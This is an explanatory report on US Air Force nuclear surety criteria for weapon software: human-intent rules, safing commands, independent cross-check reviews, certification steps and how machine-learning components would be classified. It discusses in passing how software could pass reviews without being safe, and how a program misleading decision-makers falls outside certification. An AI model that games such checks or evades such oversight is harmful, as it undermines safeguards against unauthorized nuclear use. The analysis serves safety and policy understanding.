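The software also may not repair a damaged prearm signal or authorization code. Random events would match a pattern of 20 two-valued events about once in a million attempts. If a program accepted and corrected any sequence with up to two wrong events, it would accept 211 sequences, including the correct one, and the chance of a random match would rise to about one in 5,000.

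The manual makes an exception for mathematically deterministic error correction, such as the Reed-Solomon codes that protect data on discs. These methods add check values to the data so that valid messages differ from each other in several places and a random message is rarely close to one. A standard code with ten extra check bits can correct two errors in a 20-bit message, and a random 30-bit sequence would decode to the right message about once in 2.3 million attempts. The exception is reasonable because the check bits offset the added risk of accepting messages that contain errors. A program that guessed the intended signal from context would lack this protection.

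### When software may send the final signal

After requiring two human affirmations, the manual adds that the software "may automate the final irreversible Critical Signal" if people have already satisfied the requirements for human intent. Either of these sequences of separate actions is enough:

- prearming and authorization;
- prearming and release, or prearming and launch.

Authorization counts only if it happens during the nuclear mission. If the crew entered the permissive action link code before the mission started, the software needs a human release or launch action as well as prearming.

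Designers would want this clause for timing the release of a bomb. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 125 meters in half a second, so a person who pressed the release button half a second late would shift the point of release by that distance. Once the crew have decided to release the bomb, software can calculate the right moment and send the signal then.

Read alone, the clause permits more than this. It sets no maximum delay between the human actions and the automated signal, and it does not limit the conditions the software may wait for. It would therefore let a crew prearm and authorize a weapon and leave a program to release it later.

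The U.S. Air Force design manual closes most of that gap. Nuclear consent must still be present at the moment of release, so the crew cannot give it and then withdraw from the process. An aircraft that can release several nuclear weapons also needs a separate human action for each target. A missile launch requires someone to deliberately operate the launch control device, so prearming and authorization alone would not be enough there either. Because certifiers apply the strictest criterion that fits, in practice the clause mostly lets software choose when to carry out a release or launch that people have already ordered. The largest remaining gap is for an aircraft that carries a single nuclear weapon, because the rule about separate targets does not apply to it.

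### Rules for the whole missile system

Chapter 7 of the design manual allows a missile launch only through intentional operation of the authorization and launch control devices. No other system or subsystem may authorize a launch, start a launch sequence, launch a missile or start its propulsion.

This rule restricts which devices may begin a launch, whatever technology they use. The authorization and launch control devices may contain software, and in a modern system they would. A warning network, a maintenance computer or the missile's own guidance computer may not begin a launch, however reliable it is. An engineer who wanted to add a program that could begin one would have to build it into one of the permitted devices, where the rules on human affirmations and unique signals apply.

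The design manual also requires that, before an Emergency Action Message arrives, the weapon system not contain enough information to generate a launch. This is a stronger protection than a rule about how programs behave, because reviewers would have to consider every fault in every program to show that none will ever send a launch command by mistake. Without the necessary information, even a faulty program cannot send a valid command. This protection ends when the message arrives, and safety then depends more on the crew and on the separation between commands.

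The chapter also requires that launch control points receive a visible and audible indication of any attempt to operate the launch control system, and that the indication continue until an operator resets it. Airborne launch control is exempt from this rule. Devices that need a secure code must allow only a limited number of wrong entries. If any component on the path of a critical signal fails, the system must stay in a safe state or return to one.

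Crews can also stop a launch command. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which cover the Minuteman III, normally require at least two launch control centers in a squadron to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately begin to inhibit the command. The timer that follows a single launch command must be set to at least 30 minutes, so that other crews have time to recognize the command and respond.

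None of the design limits is absolute. The Air Force does not require older systems to be modified solely to meet newer criteria, although current criteria apply when it modifies them. Under the parent instruction (U.S. Air Force, 2020), a program manager may also ask the Safety Center for a deviation from either manual. The request must include measures to compensate for the deviation, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk. An outside reader therefore can't assume that every system in service follows every rule described here.

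### The ban on general-purpose computers

The U.S. Air Force software manual forbids general-purpose computers in components that affect Critical Signals, meaning components that can interpret these signals or alter them harmfully. A general-purpose computer serves multiple purposes for one or more users, unlike a processor built into equipment for a dedicated job. It can range in size from a single circuit board to a large workstation.

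The manual recommends general-purpose computers only for limited jobs, such as testing equipment or checking security credentials, because they are complex and their operating systems generally cannot guarantee a response within a fixed time. An ordinary office computer may pause while it installs an update or moves data to disk. Such a pause is harmless in a word processor, but a crew withdrawing prearm consent needs the cancellation to take effect before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

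The ban still leaves general-purpose computers a small role in carrying signals. If Critical Signal data must pass through one, a second general-purpose computer with a separate configuration can validate the data. The manual does not say how different the two configurations must be. If both computers ran the same operating system, one defect could affect both the message and the check on it, so a designer would need to show that the two are independent. Encrypting the message is a cleaner solution, because the computer carrying it then has no impact on the signal in the manual's sense.

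### Why software may make a weapon safe by itself

The requirement for a person's action applies in full only to commands that move a weapon toward use. For the Safing Command, the manual treats human intent as implicit, on the assumption that people always want a weapon to be safe unless they have said otherwise. Either an operator or the weapon system may issue it. The system should do so:

- when a person withdraws intent;
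- when the system detects a failure that can affect Critical Signals;
- when the system's status changes so that a detonation would violate human intent.

The last of these gives software the most room for judgment, and the manual offers no example of it. Elsewhere the rules are more specific. Software must return to a safe state and stop all Critical Signals if it detects an unauthorized change to its own code or an unrecoverable fault affecting those signals. A missile system must automatically try to make the weapon safe and remove its power when it detects an unsafe condition. An aircraft must automatically try to make a nuclear weapon safe before jettisoning it. If the aircraft's main power fails, a backup source must automatically provide the means to make the weapon safe and lock the release system.

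Safing Commands also take priority over every other message, and software must try to send one even if the weapon is about to lose power. According to the manual, the speed of other Critical Signals is "not a safety concern", so a slow launch command breaks no timing rule. Software may issue Safing Commands or cancel other commands unprompted, but software that does so must meet its deadlines under the worst conditions and execute in a predictable order.

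The difference follows from how the Air Force separates safety from reliability. Losing a valid prearm command is only a reliability failure, but losing the message that withdraws the crew's consent is a safety failure, because the weapon stays prearmed against their wishes. A Department of Defense handbook makes the same distinction in general terms, describing safety as a concern with "how things fail."

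The manual's "keep alive" device shows how designers can use this difference. It is a small processor or programmable chip between the main processor and the critical function, and it deactivates the critical functions when regular messages from the main processor stop arriving. Suppose the main processor sends a message every 50 milliseconds and the device waits up to 200 milliseconds for the next one. If the main processor crashes while prearm consent is active, the device removes the consent within 200 milliseconds of the last message, even if no software in the main processor is working.

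The small device mainly makes safety easier to prove. Engineers can concentrate on showing that the device, which is much simpler, will detect when the main processor stops signaling, instead of having to show that the processor, its operating system and its drivers would always be running when a crew withdrew consent. The device detects only a loss of signal, so other checks have to catch a processor that keeps running but gives wrong outputs. The manual's monitoring requirements still apply, for that reason or a similar one.

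The device probably doesn't conflict with the design manual's rule that the absence of an "arm" signal must not count as a "safe" signal. The keep-alive message isn't an arm command, and the device responds to its loss by actively switching the functions off. The software manual also recommends the device only for prearm consent and authorization, and does not mention the ignition system.

### When a wrong Safing Command is a safety failure

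The software manual doesn't specify how to classify a Safing Command that the system issues by mistake, but its treatment of lost commands implies that this is a reliability failure. If a faulty sensor makes the software cancel a valid prearm command, the result is the same as if the command had never arrived. The weapon doesn't work, and the risk of an unauthorized detonation doesn't increase.

This holds only if the weapon reaches a safe state and the crew's displays show it. If a mistaken command left the equipment only partly safe, or made a display show the weapon as safe when it was still prearmed, maintainers might handle it wrongly, and the failure would become a safety failure. To guard against this, the design manual requires a warning to the aircrew whenever the system cannot positively determine that the weapon is safe.

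Wrongly canceling a launch is a serious reliability failure. If a monitor did this to one launch in 100, about four missiles in a force of 400 would fail to launch on a valid order for that reason alone. The Department of Defense's definition of surety includes degraded effectiveness, and someone who caused such cancellations on purpose would be committing sabotage. The software manual says that none of its requirements will adversely affect reliability. This is hard to accept literally, because any rule that makes a system shut down when it detects a fault will sometimes shut down a system that would have worked. It would be fairer to say that the Air Force considers the loss of reliability worth accepting.

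### Whether an action shows informed intent

All these rules are based on the assumption that an authorized person who operates a control intends the result. The manual defines human intent as an action, so its tests can show that someone acted but not why.

The Air Force has several requirements to keep operators from giving nuclear commands they did not intend. Each nuclear command on an aircraft needs its own control or a distinct series of button presses, so that a second press of the "monitor" button can't become a command to make the weapon safe. A label may appear beside a button only if the button can start a function. When a shared screen begins to control nuclear weapons, it must indicate this unambiguously to the crew, and only one crew member at a time may control the weapon system. Alerts about abnormal conditions must stay on the screen until a person acknowledges them. These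 measures make it very likely that an operator who prearms a weapon intended to do so.

They provide much less evidence that the operator had good reasons. Both members of a Minuteman crew must authenticate an execution order before they send an enable or launch command. Authentication shows the crew that the order is valid, but not what led to it or whether the information behind it was correct.

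Military planners do not expect crews to judge for themselves whether to use a nuclear weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a US Strategic Command instruction that the institute, a research organization, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction includes a reliability figure for command and control procedures, defined as the probability that crews receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed." A crew that paused to question a valid order would presumably lower the figure. A crew's action at the console is therefore good evidence that it obeyed an authenticated order, but weak evidence that it judged independently whether to use the weapon.

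This arrangement has a reasonable defense. The Department of Defense surety standard on deliberate acts concerns only whether an act was authorized, not whether the order was wise. A crew that acts on an authenticated order meets that standard, and giving each crew a veto would move the decision from the president to dozens of junior officers. Engineers can also test whether a switch works, but they have no way to test a person's reasons.

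The defense is convincing for accidents and unauthorized launches, which the standards address. It does not cover the quality of the decision to use a weapon, which depends on people and systems higher up, outside the scope of the manuals. The software manual covers monitoring, so it applies if a cockpit display misleads a crew about the state of a weapon. But if a program misleads the officials who give the order, the crew's actions still count as human intent, and every check described above would succeed. Such a program could influence the use of a weapon without handling a Critical Signal, and the Air Force criteria would not require anyone to certify it.

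## How nuclear critical software is verified and certified

Nuclear critical software has to pass a series of reviews before it flies with a nuclear weapon, and the engineers who wrote it do not decide whether it passes. Suppose the program office for a nuclear-armed bomber wants to change the software that reads the crew's consent switches, because worn switches sometimes give flickering readings. Even a change of a few lines has to go through these reviews, because the software is nuclear critical.

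### From proposed change to fielded release

The main steps come from the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction that the service last amended in March 2026.

1. The program office writes a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and its likely effect on certification, and the program manager approves it. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center circulates the statement to the offices that own each part of certification. They decide whether the change needs any action. If it doesn't, the center sends a letter of no impact.
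2. If it does, the center drafts a basic Certification Requirements Plan that lists the tasks, and the program manager adds how and when the program will do them. The Air Force Safety Center approves the requirements for nuclear safety, and the Nuclear Weapons Center approves the whole plan.
3. The Safety Center decides what kind of software review the change needs. For the consent software, the program office chooses an independent reviewer, and the Safety Center approves both the choice and the reviewer's plan.
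4. The program office writes a nuclear surety evaluation, which sets out how the software meets each criterion and recommends certification, with restrictions if necessary. The Safety Center can ask another organization to check it.
5. The Safety Center decides whether to issue a nuclear safety design certification letter.
6. When all the required design approvals are in place, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a design certification summary.
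7. The command that operates the bomber certifies that the first unit's people can use the new version safely, if the plan calls for it. The Nuclear Weapons Center then issues a nuclear certification summary.
8. The operating command authorizes release, and the program manager sends the software to units through a technical order, an official set of instructions for using or maintaining equipment.

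Design certification has up to four parts, which cover nuclear safety, compatibility between the aircraft and the weapon, the safety rules for the weapon system, and the technical orders. The Certification Requirements Plan specifies which parts apply, so a small software fix may not need new safety rules.

The U.S. Air Force parent instruction requires the surety evaluation at least 60 days before the program needs its certification, or 120 days before a safety study if the change requires one. An independent check of the evaluation is due 20 days before the certification is needed, so the checkers have at most 40 days if the program office submits its evaluation at the 60-day deadline. That would be very short for examining unfamiliar code, but the software reviewers are supposed to work alongside the program throughout development.

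The Master Nuclear Certification List is the sole authority on whether an item is certified. An item marked "Design" has passed design certification but not operational certification, and units may not use it in nuclear operations. They may use an item marked "Nuclear," subject to any restrictions in its entry. The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last working day of each month, or sooner if necessary, and commands must review the changes at least monthly. Allied air forces that carry US bombs cannot open the list, so the center sends them an extract as a spreadsheet.

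The Air Force can release software for conventional missions or training before it is fully certified. A bomber that also flies conventional missions could therefore receive a new version that it is not yet allowed to use with nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of software review

The Safety Center chooses among Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) and Nuclear Safety Regression Testing. The U.S. Air Force software manual distinguishes them as follows:

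| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Software that starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal, shares memory with software that affects one, or protects a weapon without human involvement | Software that carries targeting data, supplies navigation data, tests weapon equipment, relays signals or helps people protect a weapon | A change to other software that might affect Critical Signals, or a rebuild of critical software from unchanged source code |
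| What it must show | The system performs authorized functions and nothing else | The software meets the nuclear safety requirements | The change has not allowed unauthorized Critical Signals or blocked Safing Commands |
| Who does it | An independent organization | An independent organization | The developer, or an organization the program office designates |
| Does it look for sabotage? | Yes | No | No |

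Human involvement can lower the level of review. A program that helps guards protect a weapon needs an NSATE, but it needs an NSCCA if it is solely responsible for that protection, with no human in the loop. The National Security Agency or another approved agency can certify a security system instead.

Software that combines data from several sources can require a higher level of evaluation than the sources themselves. For example, a weapon system might use an inertial navigation unit and a radar, which work on different physical principles. Neither necessarily needs an NSATE, because each can expose errors in the other. But the software that merges their data into one position would probably need an NSCCA, because an error there could affect navigation validation.

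The manual is more lenient about test equipment and appears to exempt updates that change only the numerical limits of a test. This saves work when engineers adjust a voltage range slightly, but a limit set too wide could let a faulty part pass. Elsewhere, the manual treats data files as software for this kind of reason.

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken anything. The developer must run all its tests that Critical Signals operate only when authorized and that Safing Commands always work. It must also test the connections between changed and critical software, since tests of the whole system may miss errors there. If the developer rebuilds critical software without changing its source code, it should show that the result is identical to the certified version.

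### "And nothing else"

An NSATE establishes that software does what the nuclear safety requirements call for. An NSCCA must also establish that the system performs only authorized functions, when authorized, "and nothing else." Ruling out everything else is much harder because reviewers must look for behavior that nobody has described.

For required behavior, the reviewers turn the certification plan into broad Nuclear Safety Objectives, then detailed Nuclear Safety Requirements, then tests. For the consent software, an objective might be that the aircraft cannot release a weapon without consent. A requirement might set a time limit for the software to cancel a release after a crew member withdraws consent, and a test would withdraw consent at many points in the sequence. The reviewers have to show that every objective leads to a requirement and every requirement comes from an objective.

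Tracing requirements to code won't reveal unwanted behavior that no requirement describes, so the NSCCA team must write its own procedures to look for sabotage and unintended actions. Testing alone won't find everything. If a routine reads a 64-bit number and fails for only one value, testing every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A reviewer might find the faulty instruction within hours by reading the code.

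The manual therefore tells reviewers to evaluate the source code. All of the code, including any generated by a tool, must be intelligible and easy to audit. Design documents and models can help but cannot be the sole basis for the evaluation. The manual acknowledges that running the software is more likely than reading the code to reveal odd behavior in a complex system. The final review must use hardware equivalent to the real equipment, or a simulation that the reviewers can show is equivalent.

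When developers modify certified software that needs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the analysis team must also examine every system component that connects to it. A ten-line change to the consent software could therefore require a review of the displays, the release system and the weapon interface. Even then, inspection and testing cannot prove that a large program will never do anything beyond its intended functions. The requirement that software do "nothing else" probably works best as a rule about the burden of proof, under which reviewers treat any behavior without an authorized purpose as a defect.

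### Keeping reviewers apart from developers

For an NSCCA or NSATE, the reviewers must be independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work. The two groups may not belong to the same company. If both are government organizations, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency.

The developer may not hire a former reviewer onto its development team for three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer. If the last two official releases were five years apart, the wait is five years. It may still employ the person on a different program. Reviewers also sign nondisclosure agreements covering their methods.

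These rules mainly keep developers from learning how the reviewers look for problems. A developer who knew the tests could write software that passed them without being safe. The manual sets no waiting period for moves in the other direction, from developer to review team, so the general requirement for independence has to prevent developers from judging their own work.

For the same reason, reviewers' reports should not reveal which procedure found a problem. Ordinary reports go to the program office, but reports of apparent sabotage must go directly to the Safety Center. NSATE reviewers may borrow the developer's tests but may not give improved versions back. A drawback of this secrecy is that developers who learn only that something is wrong may fix that one error and miss others like it.

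The program office chooses the reviewers, although it also wants its software approved on time. Several rules offset this conflict of interest. The Safety Center has to approve the choice, and it receives the final report directly from the reviewers. The program office should also give the Safety Center evidence of the reviewers' independence at least once a year.

### Comparing the software bit for bit

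The aircraft runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. At the end of an NSCCA or NSATE, the reviewers should therefore rebuild the program from the source code they reviewed and compare the result, bit for bit, with the developer's version. This checks that the developer's version matches the code they reviewed.

The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same output. Some compilers insert the date or arrange parts of a program differently each time, and these harmless differences would make a real one harder to notice. The manual asks developers to make their builds reproducible.

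Reviewers use the same compiler and related tools as the developer, but should obtain their own copies from the original supplier. If a tool was corrupted at the developer's site, the reviewers' version of the program would then differ from the developer's. A defect in the supplier's product would affect both versions, so comparing them would not reveal it. Testing the finished program on realistic hardware provides some protection against such defects.

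### Why critical software can't be updated continuously

The Air Force does not allow continuous delivery for nuclear critical software. In this practice, which many software companies use to release small updates every day, automated tests check each change and the system then sends it to users with little further review. Attachment 2 of the U.S. Air Force software manual explains that continuous delivery assumes the program's own testing is enough, while nuclear certification requires a check by an independent organization.

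The certifiers also accept only complete releases. A program office should not submit a release with a known nuclear safety problem and promise to fix it in the next one. The attachment notes that US and European aviation regulators and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also rely on independent checks of safety-critical software.

Developers may still work in short cycles and build new versions daily, because the restriction applies only to what they deliver for operational use. A later paragraph of the attachment extends its opening rule to anything that needs an NSATE, including some software that is not nuclear critical.

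A weapon system can update its other software continuously if the design keeps that software from affecting the critical part. Take a program that records faults for maintenance crews. To update it every week, the designers would have to meet these conditions:

- The recorder runs on a different processor from the critical software, or in a separate area of memory that the operating system strictly enforces.
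- The critical software accepts no data or commands from the recorder.
- The critical software sends out status reports automatically, without waiting for a request.
- The reports travel over a physically one-way connection.
- Any Critical Signal that leaves the critical software's immediate control is encrypted, and the recorder cannot decrypt it.

The recorder may not request reports from the critical software, because a request is also an input. If requests were allowed, a faulty update to the recorder might make it send a million per second or send a malformed one, and the critical software would have to handle them. A shared data line that relies on a controller to manage traffic also doesn't count as one-way, since a change to the outside software could change how the connection behaves.

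The independent reviewers check the design and the release process. Regression tests must run automatically on every release, and the program office should not cut them to meet a deadline. If the Safety Center and the reviewers are satisfied, the center should allow regular updates without certifying each one. The center can still order a new review of unchanged critical software if it thinks the combined effect of many small changes elsewhere warrants one.

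This arrangement suits software that only needs to receive information. It doesn't help with a program whose output the critical software needs, such as one that supplies a corrected position. Such a program must be recertified after every change, however minor.

### Safety studies and safety rules

Certifiers check whether equipment and software meet detailed criteria, while safety studies examine whether the whole weapon system, including its crews and procedures, meets the four surety standards. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual assigns these studies to the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group. Members must be at least lieutenant colonels, Navy commanders or civilians of equal rank, unless the chair grants an exception. They must not be directly responsible for designing or producing the system.

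The first study comes before full-scale engineering begins, while changes still cost little. One or two optional studies may follow during development. A pre-operational study must finish early enough for safety rules to be in force 60 days before the system enters service. An operational review follows within two years, and then at least every five years. Officials can also order a special study after an accident, a significant modification or the discovery of an unsafe condition.

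The group uses two kinds of analysis, both of which include software. An inadvertent launch analysis covers combinations of component failures and human errors that could launch or release a weapon by accident. An unauthorized launch analysis covers deliberate human acts, and only people with a strict need to know may see it.

The group can conclude that a system meets the standards, that it does not, or that nobody can verify whether it does. The third option matters for complex software because the group doesn't have to treat missing evidence as proof that the system passes or fails. Unless the group finds that the system meets the standards, it has to identify the limitations that prevent safe operation. Members who disagree sign a minority opinion. If the group finds a hazard, its chair may recommend stopping operations immediately.

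New rules are supposed to pass from the group's study through the Pentagon and back to the military service within 60 days. If that is too slow, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment can approve interim rules for up to six months. Interim rules allow storage, maintenance, training, transport and operations in response to a valid release order, but not the use of nuclear weapons in exercises. A weapon system could therefore be used in war before the full approval process was complete.

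### When a design misses a criterion

A program manager whose design cannot meet a criterion can send a memorandum to the operating command. It describes the conflict, the effect on surety and the measures that would compensate. The command supports or opposes the request, and the Safety Center then decides whether the program must comply, obtain a deviation or change the system or its documents. The U.S. Air Force parent instruction recognizes three categories:

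- A technical deviation provides essentially the same surety by other means and can last indefinitely.
- A temporary deviation needs compensating measures and lasts up to 12 months.
- A permanent deviation leaves a vulnerability that is impossible or too expensive to correct. It needs compensating measures, and the command reviews it every year.

If a program uses alternative measures to reduce the risk, it must also estimate the remaining risk with a rigorous probabilistic assessment. The Air Force rates risk by combining an event's probability over the system's life, from one in ten to one in a trillion, with its severity, from a local scattering of plutonium to a full nuclear detonation. The usual military scale stops at "high" risk, but the Air Force added "very high," "extreme" and "existential" for nuclear weapons.

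The instruction is somewhat inconsistent about the upper limit on risk. One paragraph requires the assessment to show that the risk is no greater than "high," while another explains how to find an official who can accept the higher categories. "High" is probably the normal limit, and anything above it needs a decision at Pentagon level. A major command can also approve some deviations without the Safety Center's support, but the center may then deny or withdraw the design certification.

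This method suits hardware better than software. Engineers can test a thousand switches and estimate how often they fail. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, so the probability of failure depends on how often those conditions arise, which may be unknown. A program office that breaks a coding rule may struggle to defend any number it puts in the assessment.

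### How long certification takes

The F-35A fighter provides the best public evidence. In 2012 the United States began developing the B61-12, a new version of its main air-dropped nuclear bomb, and the Air Force had to certify three aircraft to carry it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) gives the dates of design certification, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported when the F-35A completed the process:

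| Aircraft | Design certification | Operational certification |
|---|---|---|
| F-15E | 22 April 2022 | 3 August 2022 |
| B-2 | 8 July 2022 | Not complete when the inspector general's evaluation ended |
| F-35A | 29 September 2022 | 12 October 2023 |

More than a year passed between the F-35A's two certifications, compared with just over three months for the F-15E, which already had a nuclear role. The F-35 program's spokesman said the certification resulted from more than ten years of intense effort. No other new aircraft type had been certified since the early 1990s, so there are few recent cases to compare with the F-35A.

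Critics who think the process is too slow can cite the Air Force's 2022 budget request, in which the service wrote that "extensive certification requirements" would prolong the F-35A's nuclear work throughout Block 4, a long series of hardware and software upgrades (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2021). Delay can also reduce safety, because nuclear critical software with a known security flaw may stay in service while the correction goes through review. Attachment 2 makes no exception for urgent fixes.

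Defenders can reply that the F-35A finished certification about three months before the January 2024 date the United States had promised its NATO allies. The whole Block 4 upgrade also had years of rising costs and delays, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Recent delays elsewhere have mostly had causes other than certification. Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, will cost at least $141 billion, and its first flight has slipped by about four years to March 2028, according to Air Force Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). GAO attributes the program's major software risk to the Air Force and its contractor, which had not settled the software's design or how to measure progress more than five years after development began. Auditors blamed a four-month delay to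 the new nuclear cruise missile largely on the poor condition of the older aircraft used in testing, according to TWZ's *Poor B-52 Readiness Creating Testing Challenges For New AGM-181A Nuclear Cruise Missile*.

The defenders have the stronger argument on these programs, but the evidence is limited. None of these accounts reports how much of the schedule went to independent software review or how many dangerous errors the reviewers found. Sentinel's software has not yet gone through most of the process, and late design work could leave reviewers less time.

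Unclear rules are a better documented problem. The DoD inspector general found that the Air Force had met its requirements for all three aircraft, but that F-35 officials had struggled to interpret the rules on reviewers' independence. The Safety Center accepted the F-35A review only after an exchange of letters. The inspector general, Robert Storch, warned in his office's announcement that without clearer guidance the Air Force "risks incorrectly certifying" aircraft.

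The Air Force agreed to define technical, managerial and financial independence in the software manual by April 2025, and to explain when reviewers may use a contractor's laboratory, but the Safety Center was still rewriting the manual in June 2025. Even after its March 2026 amendment, the certification instruction refers program managers to a separate instruction on nuclear safety design certification that the Air Force had replaced six years earlier.

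## Where machine-learning components would fall under the criteria

The U.S. Air Force software manual does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence (AI). Its tests depend on what a component can affect, not how it was built, so they can apply to a trained model much as they do to ordinary code. The classifications below are this report's application of the published text, not Air Force rulings. The Air Force Safety Center decides what each component needs and could disagree.

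The manual's text may also change. The Safety Center's rewrite is partly meant to "keep up with emerging technology," Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The August 2022 version still seems to be the latest public one. Neither Segura's article nor the Department of the Air Force's January 2026 surety policy mentions AI.

More general military guidance does cover AI. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft program offices on certifying such functions as airworthy. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. These documents address airworthiness and testing, so they do not determine which nuclear review a component needs.

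### Why a trained model counts as software

A trained model usually consists of a file of weights and a program that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. Paragraph 2.1.1.1 of the software manual counts data files that affect the weapon system as software, which would be enough to cover the weights. The manual's broader phrase about "automatic translation from a design language" fits less well, because training produces weights from examples, such as photographs, which are not a design language. If a manufacturer builds the model permanently into a chip, paragraph 2.2.3 applies the criteria to the chip according to the data it handles.

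Retraining a model therefore changes the software, even if the program that runs it stays the same. Paragraphs 5.1.1.6 and 5.1.2.5 can also require a new review when an unchanged model is moved to a different processor. Processors may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If a model raises an alarm for any score above 0.5, a difference in the seventh decimal place could decide whether a borderline case sets off the alarm.

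Under the U.S. Air Force design manual, certifiers evaluate the design of a physical part before anyone makes it, and the Safety Center has no obligation to check that the manufacturer followed the design. This would not work for a machine-learning model, because a training plan does not determine exactly how the finished model will behave. The software manual avoids this problem because reviewers evaluate the version that the program office expects to field.

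### Models that create or check a command

An aircraft designer might replace a consent switch with a speech-recognition model, so that a crew member could give prearm consent by speaking. Because the model would turn sound into a command, it would initiate a Critical Signal. Under paragraph 5.1.2.1 it would need an NSCCA, the strictest review, which also looks for sabotage.

A model could also check commands that other software creates, for instance by comparing each message with those of a normal mission and stopping any that look wrong. Paragraph 5.1.2.3 calls for an NSCCA of any component that validates a Critical Signal, including a model that can only stop commands. Losing a valid command is a reliability failure, but the equipment further along would act on the model's approval, so a mistaken approval could let an unauthorized command through. If the model could also stop a Safing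 Command, that alone would make it nuclear critical under paragraph 3.1.6.

Some models would need an NSCCA under paragraph 5.1.2.2 only because they share memory with software that affects a Critical Signal. Many machine-learning chips combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator (a circuit that does the model's arithmetic quickly), and both use the same main memory. If the consent software ran on such a chip without strict partitioning, a model on the same chip that predicted engine wear would need the same review as the consent software.

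### Navigation in a guided weapon

A machine-learning model for image-based navigation compares pictures of the ground with a stored map to estimate the weapon's position. Under paragraph 5.1.1.2, a component that provides navigation information needs an NSATE, the independent review that does not cover sabotage. The model is exempt if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources of navigation information that use different physical phenomena. A camera records light and an inertial unit measures acceleration, so their phenomena differ. If the model is exempt, the program office should record why in the nuclear surety evaluation.

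Independence is harder to show. Image-matching software often saves time by searching only the part of the map near the inertial unit's estimate. If that estimate is 3 kilometers wrong and the search extends 1 kilometer around it, the search area excludes the correct position. The model may then output the closest match it finds and appear to confirm the wrong estimate. To justify the exemption, a program office would have to show that the model can find the position without the inertial estimate, or that it reliably signals when nothing matches.

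Under a note in paragraph 5.1.1.2.2, a trained model that merged the sources into one position would most likely need an NSCCA, as any other merging software would. If designers instead trained a single network to compute position from both the pictures and the inertial measurements, there would be no separate image source to exempt, and the whole network would need an NSCCA. The manual therefore gives designers a reason to keep learned parts small and separate.

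Paragraph 3.1.5.6.1 includes validating the target's location in navigation validation. A model that recognizes the target itself would therefore need an NSCCA if its output helped to permit arming, regardless of what other sensors the weapon carried.

### Navigation used only to block release

On an aircraft, a similar model might compare the ground below with a map and block weapon release outside an authorized area. Paragraph 5.1.1.2.1 exempts navigation information from an NSATE if it acts only as a "negating input" and plays no part in navigation validation. The manual gives no reason for the exemption, but it seems to be that a mistaken block only keeps a weapon from working, and a failure to block leaves the aircraft no less safe than it would be without the model.

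The argument about missed blocks holds only if nobody relies on the model. For example, suppose the other barriers against accidental release fail once in 10,000 aircraft lifetimes, and the designers count on the model to prevent release in 99 percent of those failures. The combined probability is one in a million per aircraft lifetime, the Air Force limit for a locked release system. If the model actually prevents release in only 90 percent, the probability rises to one in 100,000. The exemption does not exclude this case, so a program office that counts the model toward a limit would need to justify skipping the review.

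An exempt model still sends information to software that affects Critical Signals, so its updates may need regression testing under paragraph 5.1.3.1, and paragraph A2.5.1.2 rules out continuous delivery. The model must also be unable to hold back a Safing Command.

### Intrusion detection

The review required for a model that checks camera images for intruders is an NSATE under paragraph 5.1.1.4 if a guard takes part and an NSCCA under paragraph 5.1.2.4 if not.

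The manual does not define how much a guard must do. Suppose a model misses one intrusion in 50 and a guard watching the same area misses one in 10. If their mistakes are independent, about one intrusion in 500 will get past both. But if the guard looks only when the model raises an alarm, at least one in 50 will go undetected. Read literally, the manual requires only an NSATE for both arrangements, because a person takes part in each. The reason for this lighter review is much weaker in the second arrangement, where the model's output determines whether anyone looks.

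### Test equipment

Before maintainers install a part that helps make a weapon safe, a model might check its electrical measurements for signs of damage. If the model could pass a damaged part, paragraph 5.1.1.3.5 calls for an NSATE. A high success rate does not exempt the model, because the criterion applies whenever a false pass is possible, and for a trained model it nearly always is. Paragraph 5.1.1.3.6 also covers software that stands in for a weapon during a test, which would include a model trained to imitate a weapon's responses.

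The exemption for updates to constants that affect only a test's limits is harder to apply to a model. Weights are constants in the programming sense, but they determine what the test measures, so retraining should not qualify. Changing the threshold on the model's output probably would. If the equipment rejects any part with a fault score above 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.7 would pass some parts that it previously rejected. This change could matter more than retraining, but it would apparently not require a new NSATE.

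### Maintenance analysis and mission planning

A model that predicts which parts of an aircraft will soon fail only needs to receive data. If it has the one-way connection and other protections in paragraph A2.5, it is not nuclear critical, and engineers could retrain it without a new certification each time.

The classification depends on how people use the predictions. If maintainers skipped the usual test of a safing part because the model predicted that the part was healthy, the model would be serving as test equipment. Paragraph 5.1.1.3 includes equipment separate from the weapon system that verifies the operation of components, so the model would then need an NSATE. A squadron could cause this change by adopting a new maintenance schedule, without altering any software.

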